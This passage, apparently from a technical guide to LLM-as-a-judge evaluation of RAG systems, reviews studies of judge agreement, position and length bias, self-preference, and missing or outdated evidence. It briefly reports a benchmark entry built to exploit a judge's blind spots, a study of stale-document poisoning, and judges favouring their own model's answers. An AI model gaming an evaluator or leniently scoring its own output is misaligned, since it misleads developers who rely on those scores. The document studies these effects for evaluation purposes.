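| Whether a fact is consistent with the evidence | 0.61 | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Whether the marked regions cover the evidence | 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.82 |

In every row the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. But the judges are compared with a majority label, which is more accurate than the individual labels behind it, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they are better than the annotators. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. Any two annotators agree on 82% of items, while the annotators' majority label is right on about 97% and the judge agrees with it on about 88%. The judge would appear better than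 the annotators even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

Agreement can also depend on the language. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) repeated the Ragas test on Romanian public administration documents. Gemini wrote a question about each of 100 extracts and answered it once with the extract and once without. Two native speakers then chose the more faithful answer. The table shows how often three Gemini models, which split the answers into claims and checked each one, made the same choice. The English column comes from a control dataset.

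| Judge | Romanian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 94% |

All three judges agreed with human raters less often in Romanian, although the two datasets may differ in more than language. In Romanian, claim-by-claim checking agreed with the raters more often than either a score from 0 to 10 or a direct choice for every judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, the score agreed with the raters 86% of the time and the direct choice 85%.

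The 96% agreement should be read as cautiously as the 95% that Es and colleagues reported on WikiEval, because in both tests the worse answer came from a model that had not seen the document. Creanga and Dinu add that Gemini also wrote the test answers it judged, which may have raised its agreement with people.

### Replacing one judge with another

The oldest of the three Gemini models was the best judge of faithfulness in Romanian, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by 12 points on the same 100 pairs. In *DocScope*, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 doubled the cost but hardly changed the agreement on facts. A newer or more expensive model may not be a better judge for a particular application, even if it is better at most things.

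Two judges can each agree well with people and still report very different results. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing a YouTube video. Three judges read each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, and decided whether the video supported it. Two annotators labelled roughly 100 claims each. The last column covers the claims on general-knowledge questions.

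| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | General claims called unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 95% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 94% | 18.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% | 90% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 agree with annotator 2 to almost the same degree. But a company that switched its judge from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.2 would see its measured rate of unsupported claims triple, with no change in the product.

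How Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose claims for human labelling helps explain this. They balanced both samples so that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half of the claims, but it flagged only around 5% of the full collection. Suppose a second judge flags everything Gemini flags, plus one in ten of the claims Gemini accepts. In a balanced sample of 100, the two judges disagree on only five claims. In the full collection, the second judge flags $5\% + 0.10 \times 95\% = 14.5\%$, nearly three times as many as Gemini. A balanced sample is good for testing whether a judge catches bad claims, but it greatly understates how much false alarms on good claims will matter in use.

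GPT-5.2 may be right about the extra claims. Of the claims it flagged, it labelled 60% to 66% as overstated, meaning that they exaggerate what is said in the video. The other two judges mostly flagged specific details that they couldn't find in the source. Annotator 1 accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the model's stricter treatment of borderline exaggeration. If a shop's policy is that exchanges are "usually" free and the assistant says they are free, reasonable people could disagree about whether the policy supports the answer. The developer has to specify in the prompt whether such answers count as supported, because different judges may otherwise label them differently.

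Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 scored the faithfulness of answers from hundreds of RAG configurations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescored 80 of them. Their average scores were close, at 0.879 and 0.860, but about a third of the scores for individual answers differed by more than 0.1, and Kendall's tau between the two sets was only 0.38.

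Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 220 examples under the same instructions, and its kappa with GPT-5.1 was 0.35. Two annotators had validated the metric with GPT-5.1 as the judge, but with agreement this low, their validation doesn't apply to Opus 4.7. In *DocScope*, by contrast, GPT and Claude models each agreed with people at close to 0.8. The difference is most likely due to the task, since a whole-answer score depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims as well as on how it checks each one.

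The study concludes that the order of its four main RAG designs held up under a different judge, and that readers should treat the exact scores as approximate. The conclusion about order is convincing where the scores are far apart. On a collection of 200,000 documents, the fastest design scored 0.46 and the two most elaborate ones scored 0.838 and 0.843. No plausible change of judge would put the fastest design on top, but the difference of 0.005 between the other two is too small to show a developer which is better.

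Before switching judges, a developer should run the old and new ones on the same stored answers. If the new judge accepts 78% of answers where the old one accepted 85%, a dashboard that continues the old line will show a fall in quality even though the answers are the same. The pass mark also needs resetting. Reading a few dozen of the answers on which the two judges disagree is useful too, because judges with equal averages can fail quite different answers.

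### Errors in the human labels

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on two older collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C, each with labels from three experts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary for unsupported content. Cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree became candidates for a new human label.

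When the two models agreed with each other but contradicted the experts, the new human verdict matched the models' in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The percentages are each model's accuracy against the labels before and after the review. The SummEval figures are estimates, because Atasoy and colleagues rechecked only the first 100 of 242 conflicts and assumed the rest would turn out the same way.

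The review probably favoured the models. The two adjudicators were among the paper's authors, and they saw each model's verdict, its written explanation and the exact words it had flagged, whereas the original experts had left only a label. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, a majority vote decided it, and two of the five votes came from the two models.

The counts fit this suspicion. When both models reported an error that the experts had not, the adjudicators accepted it in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found no error but the experts had, they sided with the models in only 27 of 40. Adjudicators who see a reported error have a phrase to check and an argument against it, and may apply a stricter standard than they would have used alone. But this pattern would also appear if the models were right, because an error is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it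 out. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasons and marked words can influence the verdict.

The method also cannot catch errors that the experts and both models all missed, because nobody looked again at summaries on which they had all agreed. A fairer review would hide the models' output from at least one adjudicator and include a random sample of these summaries.

Some label errors come from the way people read. Benchmarks usually assume that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is, but *Averaging Bias* presents evidence that people who give one label to a whole summary are more forgiving. The study had five open models judge every sentence in four collections, then tested whether the lowest or the average sentence verdict correlated better with the human label.

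On two of the collections, the average had a higher correlation than the lowest for all five models. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest. On the other two collections, the average had the higher correlation for three of the five models.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence fails a sound summary under the strict rule but has much less effect on its average. To rule this out, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and worked out how often a model would have to be wrong for the average to agree better with the human raters even if they had followed the strict rule. All five models were wrong less often than that.

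An annotator then reviewed summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. In the two of the four collections that are part of LLM-AggreFact, 32 of the 41 flagged sentences contained real errors. These disputed summaries made up 2% of the summaries people had approved in the CNN news portion and 40% in the rest. The 40% is less certain because much of that material isn't ordinary prose, and the software often cut it into fragments that were hard to judge.

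Human raters show the same leniency within single sentences. When the researchers split human-labelled sentences into smaller claims, the average claim score again matched the human label better than the lowest score did, for all five models on both datasets. They also checked 20 sentences that people had approved but in which every model had flagged a claim. Nine contained a real error, such as a wrong number or a missing qualification.

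A judge that applies the strict rule will therefore lose marks for finding errors that the human raters let pass. Let $a$ be a judge's true accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts and $e$ the share of human labels that are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the measured agreement is

$$m = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores only 90%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. With this many errors in the labels, differences of a point or less between the leading checkers mean little.

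If the judge and the human raters tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement will make the judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose both overlook a wrong deadline whenever it comes at the end of a long and otherwise accurate answer. The judge's misses will then match the raters' labels and count as correct, and adding more labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem. A developer can check for this by planting known errors in a few dozen answers, such as changing 30 days to 60, and counting how many the judge and the raters each find.

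## How order, length, style and authorship change a judge's score

One way to test a judge for bias is to keep an answer's content the same, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the answer's place in the prompt, and check whether the verdict changes. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that order and length influenced judges' choices, and that some judges seemed to favour their own answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test framework called CALM and extended the list to twelve biases. The models used as judges in both studies are now old, so newer measurements are a better guide to the size of each effect.

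### Swapping two answers

To isolate the effect of order, a developer shows the judge the same two answers twice, the second time in reverse. If the judge picks the same slot both times, it has picked a different answer each time. Let $O_1$ be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot twice, and $O_2$ the share on which it picks the second slot twice. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = O_1 + O_2, \qquad \text{net preference for the first slot} = \frac{O_1 - O_2}{2}$$

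A judge can have a high flip rate but almost no net preference for either position. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all cut to a similar length. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS 120B picked the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. It therefore flipped on nearly a quarter of the pairs, with a net preference of only half a percentage point.

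*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent test, reports net preference as its main figure. It ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench chat answers in March and April 2026. Net preference for one slot ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that have it, so GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

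Across 16 of the judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't expose the problem. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest slot preference, but its agreement with itself across identical runs was 0.992.

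Flip rates were much higher in the summary experiment, at 24% to 53%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. Many of the summaries were probably about equally good, and the judges had to pick a winner. The favoured slot depended on the prompt's layout, and was the one next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came first, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

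A judge's slot preference on one task is a poor guide to its preference on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured one slot by only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test on chat answers. When the same model compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the same slot twice on 795 pairs, and in 794 of those it picked the second slot.

### Reducing order effects

The simplest remedy for order effects is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which a swapping method raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

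Letting the judge answer "equal" often made its verdict, by itself, more likely to change with the order. Zarei and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever the verdict changed with the order, including from "equal" to a winner. When they added the option to a plain prompt about overall quality, disagreement rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1's disagreement rate rose from 53% to 70%, even though the model almost never chose "equal".

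The "equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of the summaries on one criterion, such as consistency with the article, and then compared them. For GPT-4o mini, with the article last, disagreement was 82% with neither the option nor the analysis, 61% with the option alone, 63% with the analysis alone, and 36% with both. Across all eight settings, the combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

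Much of that stability came from ties. With both changes, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and consistently named a winner on only 9% to 29%. A developer choosing between two versions of an application could get very few usable verdicts. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results don't show whether people would also have called those pairs equal.

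Order affected judgements of faithfulness less than judgements of content. Even with both changes, the median disagreement rate was 43% when judges chose the more informative summary, 15% when they chose the one more consistent with the article, and 4% for fluency. A criterion that judges can check seems to help, but 15% is still high, because the order of the summaries can't change which one is more consistent.

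### Order when there is only one answer

Most faithfulness judges score one answer at a time, so there is no first or second answer. The prompt still presents the possible scores, the retrieved passages and often several claims in a particular order.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring rubric as a multiple-choice question and finds that judges favour options in certain positions. The effect was statistically significant across six judges and four datasets, and its direction depended on the model. The shoe shop's prompt describes score 5 first and score 1 last, so a judge that favours the first option would give scores that are too high. The paper proposes running the prompt several times with the scores in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position, and combining the results.

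The position of the evidence may also affect the score. Earlier research found that language models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long context. If the 30-day rule is in the third of five retrieved passages, a judge might miss it and accept an answer that says 60 days. That research didn't measure faithfulness judges, but a developer can easily test one by taking answers with a known error, moving the passage that contradicts them to each position in turn, and counting how often the judge catches the error.

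When a judge checks several items in one prompt, an early item can influence the verdicts on later ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes earlier work on search results in which the relevance of the first documents in a batch shifted the grades of the rest, more for some models than for others. Ragas sends all of an answer's claims to the judge together, so the judge might be more likely to accept a claim that follows three clearly supported ones than the same claim alone. In *DocScope*, batching reduced agreement slightly, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Checking each claim in its own call removes the influence of earlier claims. Shuffling the claims does not remove it, but stops the same claims from benefiting every time.

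### Longer answers

The effect of length is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more information. In the Guardian experiment, the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided pairs when length was unconstrained. Winners were 13 to 14 words longer on average. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since 14 words are enough to include another finding.

Zarei and colleagues then controlled the length of the summaries. A program counted the words in each summary, told the model how far it was from a target of 10% of the article's length, and had it rewrite the summary until it came within a tenth of the target. Asking for a word count had put only 7% to 60% of first drafts in that range, depending on the model. After rewriting, the longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, and winners were only about one word longer on average. The drop from 74% to 57% shows how much the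 choice of winner depended on length or on whatever came with it. The rewriting may have removed facts as well as words, so the comparison can't separate the two.

Length hardly affected judges' verdicts on chat answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, which is indistinguishable from zero in a set of 2,391 comparisons. They compare this with studies from around 2023 that attributed much larger effects to style and length, and warn that their result comes from a single prompt. The Guardian experiment may have produced a different result because of its task. A few more words can add a fact to a 100-word summary, whereas a long chat answer can easily run on without adding anything.

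Some judges favour shorter answers, for a purely arithmetical reason. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, studied models that don't write a verdict. A script instead calculates how probable the model finds each answer and picks the more probable one. The usual score adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t)$$

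where $r_t$ is the $t$-th token and $T$ the number of tokens. Each term is negative, so every extra token lowers the score. If the average term is −0.5, an answer of 10 tokens scores −5 and an equally plausible one of 40 tokens scores −20. Dividing by $T$ gives both −0.5. Most of the 14 open models that Franzone and colleagues tested with the summed score favoured short answers and did little better than chance overall. Training on legal and general examples in which the better answer wasn't systematically shorter or longer, together with dividing by $T$, produced judges up to 25.6 points more accurate than the untrained ones on their legal benchmark.

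A faithfulness judge that scores one answer has no longer rival to prefer. Length can still affect a claim-by-claim score, but mainly through padding.

### Formatting and citations

Recent studies have produced much less evidence on formatting and claims of authority. Neither Norman and colleagues nor Zarei and colleagues measured their effects. A test of formatting would compare a judge's scores for the same sentences written as a paragraph and as a bulleted list with bold headings. A test of authority would add "according to consumer law experts" to a claim and change nothing else.

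*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines authority bias as deferring to responses that cite sources. In a RAG application, though, a citation is often a good reason to trust an answer, so a judge is biased if it gives credit for a citation that doesn't support the claim. To test for this, a developer could cite the shop's returns policy after the sentence "The exchange is free", which the policy doesn't support, and check whether the judge's score rises.

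A judge that has the passages can check such a citation, but one that compares answers without them can only see that a source is named. The effect is therefore probably stronger in open preference judging than in faithfulness scoring. Developers can remove formatting and citation marks before scoring an answer's claims, then check the citations separately, as the TREC support prompt does.

### How judges weigh refusal, faithfulness and completeness

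Judges also differ in what they value when the criteria conflict. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built a test of this called ContextualJudgeBench. It has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with its source text. The judge's instructions set out a strict order of priorities:

1. Prefer a refusal if the text doesn't contain the answer, and an answer if it does.
2. If both responses attempt an answer, prefer the more faithful one.
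3. If they are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

A judge sees each pair of responses in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right one both times, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. SFRJudge, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for judging, averaged 51.4%.

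In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) later trained judges of 7 to 24 billion parameters on only 4,000 pairs of RAG answers. These judges score each response separately, which makes order irrelevant but raises the score for guessing to 50%. The table shows results on the question-answering pairs.

| Better response in the pair | o1 | GPT-4o | SFRJudge 70B | RAGferee 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
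| An answer, not a needless refusal | 96.0% | 64.0% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| A refusal, not an invented answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 32.4% | 81.6% |
| The more faithful answer | 84.4% | 68.0% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| The more complete answer | 48.4% | 39.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| The more concise answer | 15.3% | 12.9% | 44.7% | 76.5% |
| *Guessing* | *25%* | *25%* | *25%* | *50%* |

The general models did worse than chance on conciseness, choosing the longer answer more often than not. The concise answers averaged 116 tokens and the longer ones 281. The judges also often chose an invented answer over a refusal, even though their instructions put refusals first. A shop that used such comparisons to choose an assistant could pick one that invents delivery terms.

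Judges sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. When only choices based on the right criterion counted, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop was on completeness and conciseness, while judges usually applied the right criterion to refusals and faithfulness.

Giving the judge only the relevant criterion, without the list of priorities, helped most on conciseness and refusals, but the overall gain was small. Training on RAG examples helped much more. The 24-billion-parameter RAGferee judge averaged 75.2%, compared with 59.7% for the best earlier judge of the same type. It reached only 56.9% when Coman and colleagues trained it on the same pairs without the retrieved text.

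The gap between RAGferee and o1 is smaller than it looks because the scores for guessing differ. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1, RAGferee scores 0.50 and o1 scores 0.40. Both are well behind current models, which may handle refusals better. It still seems sensible to score refusals separately, so that the weight given to honesty doesn't depend on one overall preference.

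### Judges that score their own model's answers

Developers often use the same model to write answers and to judge them. If the model scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, the cause may be self-preference, or its answers may be better.

Suppose a GPT judge gives GPT's answers an average of 8.2 and Gemini's 7.4, while judges from other companies give the same answers 8.0 and 7.5. The gap is 0.8 with the GPT judge and 0.5 with the others, so only the extra 0.3 suggests self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar correction by subtracting a trusted score for each answer from the judge's own score.

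Difficult questions can also make a judge seem more biased towards its own answers than it is. A judge that gets a question wrong will tend to rate its own wrong answer as correct, and may do the same for another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a comparable model.

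Some studies find self-preference even after such corrections. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect, and telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names doesn't eliminate it. On Arena Hard, a set of open-ended requests, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

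### The Eval-Pair Matrix

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) planted false information in retrieved passages to test whether a judge, when judging faithfulness, overlooks errors in its own model's answers. The study started with 300 questions from GaRAGe, a dataset of questions with human-written answers and source passages. For each question, a language model picked a fact on which the answer depended and rewrote every passage that contained it. In one case, it changed the rise in league attendance credited to the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut season from 48% to 35%. After checks that the new passages were consistent and no longer gave away the original fact, 275 questions remained for the main analysis.

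GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages and were not told about the alterations. An answer of "35%" matched the altered passage but contradicted the original. The table shows what percentage of the answers with the planted error each judge flagged.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
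|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **78.1** | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8 | **79.6** | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 85.0 | **90.6** |

The bold figures are for judges scoring their own model. Comparing them with the rest of the same row would be misleading, because the three generators wrote different answers and errors in some were easier to find. Selvam and Ghosh instead compared the judges on the same answer. Count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. If $f_{\text{own}}$ is the verdict of the model that wrote the answer, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the verdicts of the other two, the difference is

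$$d = f_{\text{own}} - \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}$$

A negative average would mean that models are lenient toward their own answers. Over all answers with the planted error, the average was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so there was no clear sign of leniency.

The averages by generator were −3.8 for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. Gemini flagged the most errors no matter which model wrote the answers, which raises its own figure and lowers the other two. The averages therefore do not show that GPT and Grok are lenient towards their own answers or that Gemini is especially strict with its own. These differences in strictness largely cancel out in the overall average.

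On answers that had avoided the planted error, however, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). The other judges' extra flags may not have been false alarms. A human reviewer examined 88 verdicts, including 25 apparent false alarms. In 22 of the 25, the judge had found a different, genuine error. In two, the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for example, had avoided a planted claim about the US financial regulator, the SEC, but wrongly credited the SEC with another body's accounting rule.

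Selvam and Ghosh attribute the 4.3-point gap to a mismatch between the labels, which covered only the planted error, and the judges, which checked for any error. They don't regard the gap as evidence of self-leniency. But if most of the extra flags were correct, a judge that raised fewer of them on its own model's answers was missing real errors there. Differences in strictness can't easily explain the gap either, since it was negative for all three models.

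The planted errors also came from the altered passages rather than from the generators' own habits. A model is probably most likely to overlook a mistake it would make itself, such as misreading a policy in a particular way, and the main test couldn't detect that. Nearly all of the apparent false alarms were in answers that refused or reported conflicting evidence, so the gap may not extend to ordinary answers. One reviewer and 25 cases are too few to settle this.

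### Why the results differ by task

The Eval-Pair Matrix result for planted errors fits *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), which reported that the self-preference found elsewhere didn't carry over to RAG. A likely reason is that a judge can check a factual claim, such as whether attendance rose by 48% or 35%, against the passage. When a judge is asked which of two medical answers is better, it has to decide how much detail, caution and explanation a good answer needs, and if it wrote one of them, it made those decisions the same way.

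Familiar wording may also contribute to self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research suggesting that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this effect by having models make selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

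A checkable criterion doesn't always remove the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that found judges favouring models from their own family even when they scored against a rubric. Using the same model to write and judge answers looks less risky for faithfulness than for overall quality, but using a judge from another company is a simple precaution. Panels of judges, which a later section covers, are another option. If the same model must do both jobs, a second judge should score a sample of the same answers, including refusals.

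### One model family as ranker and judge

A related problem arises when one language model ranks the retrieved passages and another grades their relevance. Both models estimate relevance, so the judge may score a ranker higher for estimating it in a similar way. Balog and colleagues tested this on 97 search queries whose results already had human relevance labels. Several rankers reordered the top 100 results of a keyword search. For comparison, they also used the human labels to order the same results perfectly, then degraded that order by swapping good results with bad ones.

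The scores below are for the 43 queries from 2019. A score of 1 means the most relevant passages are all at the top.

| Ranking | Scored with human labels | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect order, with the first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ranked by RankT5, an older language model | 0.731 | 0.916 |
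| Keyword search alone | 0.506 | 0.712 |

According to the human labels, even the damaged ordering was better than either model's ranking, but the Gemini judge put both models' rankings above the perfect ordering. Part of this reversal comes from the design, because the perfect ordering was built from the same labels later used to score it. A second group of people would also have disagreed with some of those labels and marked the perfect ordering down. But such disagreement alone wouldn't obviously explain why the Gemini judge put every language-model ranker on top.

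When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages for 4,000 query-passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewrites slightly lower relevance grades than the originals, so the judge didn't simply prefer text written by a language model. A shared notion of relevance seems to matter more than style.

Choosing a ranker and a judge from different families may not be enough, since RankT5 benefited almost as much as the Gemini ranker. Developers face the greatest risk when they replace a keyword search with a language-model ranker, because the judge may overstate the improvement. To check this, people should label the top few passages from both versions for a sample of questions. Someone who knows how the judge works can also exploit the overlap. Balog and colleagues describe a TREC RAG track entry built to do this, which came 5th in the automatic evaluation and 28th in the manual one.

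## When a high or low score misdescribes the answer

Even an unbiased judge that follows its instructions exactly can give a misleading score. It compares the answer only with the text in its prompt, which may be incomplete or out of date. The scoring formula can also penalise an honest "I don't know". Training a generator to raise its score may do so without making its answers more helpful to the reader.

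### Faithful but wrong

If the shoe shop's retriever finds only the first sentence of the returns policy, "Unworn items may be returned or exchanged within 30 days," the assistant might reply, "Yes, you can return unworn sale shoes within 30 days." The reply follows from the passage and addresses the question, so it scores well on faithfulness and relevancy. But it is wrong, because the retriever missed the sentence about sale items.

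Faithfulness scores hardly change when the retriever misses needed information. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, two of the five retrieval methods scored 0.874 and 0.775 on contextual recall, which measures how much of the needed information the retriever found. The answers based on them had the same average faithfulness score, 0.893.

Outdated passages cause the same problem. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had changed over time. An outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A faithfulness judge shown the same document would presumably give most of these wrong answers full marks.

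Many developers include such an instruction because it stops the generator from inventing things, but it can raise faithfulness while lowering correctness. Putting a date on the document helped only modestly. Telling the models when the old information stopped applying worked almost perfectly for the larger ones, but someone has to mark the old policy as expired, or delete it, when the shop extends its deadline.

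### Evidence missing from the judge's prompt

Sometimes the generator has evidence that the judge lacks. The shop's assistant may know each branch's address from its standing instructions, but a judge that receives only the retrieved passages will mark a correct address as unsupported. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) points out that standard judge prompts have no place for these instructions.

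One study measured the effect of missing evidence by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each check 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Opus costs at least ten times as much as Gemini, but using it didn't make up for the missing documents.

A score can be too high or too low when the judge lacks evidence. In one RAGTruth example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't give a figure. The reply seemed suitably cautious, and the judge found no error in it in three runs without the passages. When given the passages, the judge identified a price range per square foot in the first one.

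When Gemini judged news summaries, its mistake was mostly to flag correct sentences. It flagged 80% of them when it couldn't see the article and 31% when it could. These figures are approximate because a second model matched the errors Gemini described to the human labels.

Giving the judge the wrong passages was worse than giving it none. On RAGTruth answers without errors, Gemini produced an average of 7.5 false alarms with the right passages, 12.4 with no passages and 20.9 with another question's passages. A logging mistake that pairs answers with the wrong context could therefore give a sound application very low scores.

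The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. Developers can probably save money by trimming the context, as long as they keep the relevant lines.

Giving the judge a human-written reference summary along with the article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference and rejected true sentences that the reference left out. On questions with one correct answer, however, adding a human-written reference answer raised balanced accuracy by about five points. The shop could reasonably give its judge a reference for "How many days do I have?", but not for "What should I know about returns?"

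### The judge's own knowledge

A judge may also rely on what it learned in training. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini checked answers to general-knowledge questions from HaluEval without a source. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. The question may have led Gemini to generate its own answer and flag any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain.

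A judge may prefer its own answer even when its prompt contains the right one. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge, but the paper gives no rate. It also suggests that newer models could be worse, though the evidence is indirect. When a passage contradicted what the model knew, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most on tasks that called for its own knowledge. That seems to show the opposite fault, a model too easily swayed by the passage.

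*Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which studies judges whose beliefs conflict with the reference answer, found no earlier systematic work on the problem. Developers can test for it by changing a well-known fact in a passage, for example by making Sydney the capital of Australia, and giving the judge two answers, "Sydney" and "Canberra". A faithfulness judge should accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra". In the shop's case, a judge might assume that the returns policy matches other shops' usual practice.

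### Honest partial answers

Customers often ask several things at once, and the documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this in a pilot with 30 cases. Each case paired a three-part question, on subjects such as visas and university admission, with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times.

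Without instructions to stay within the material, Haiku made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit gaps lowered these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

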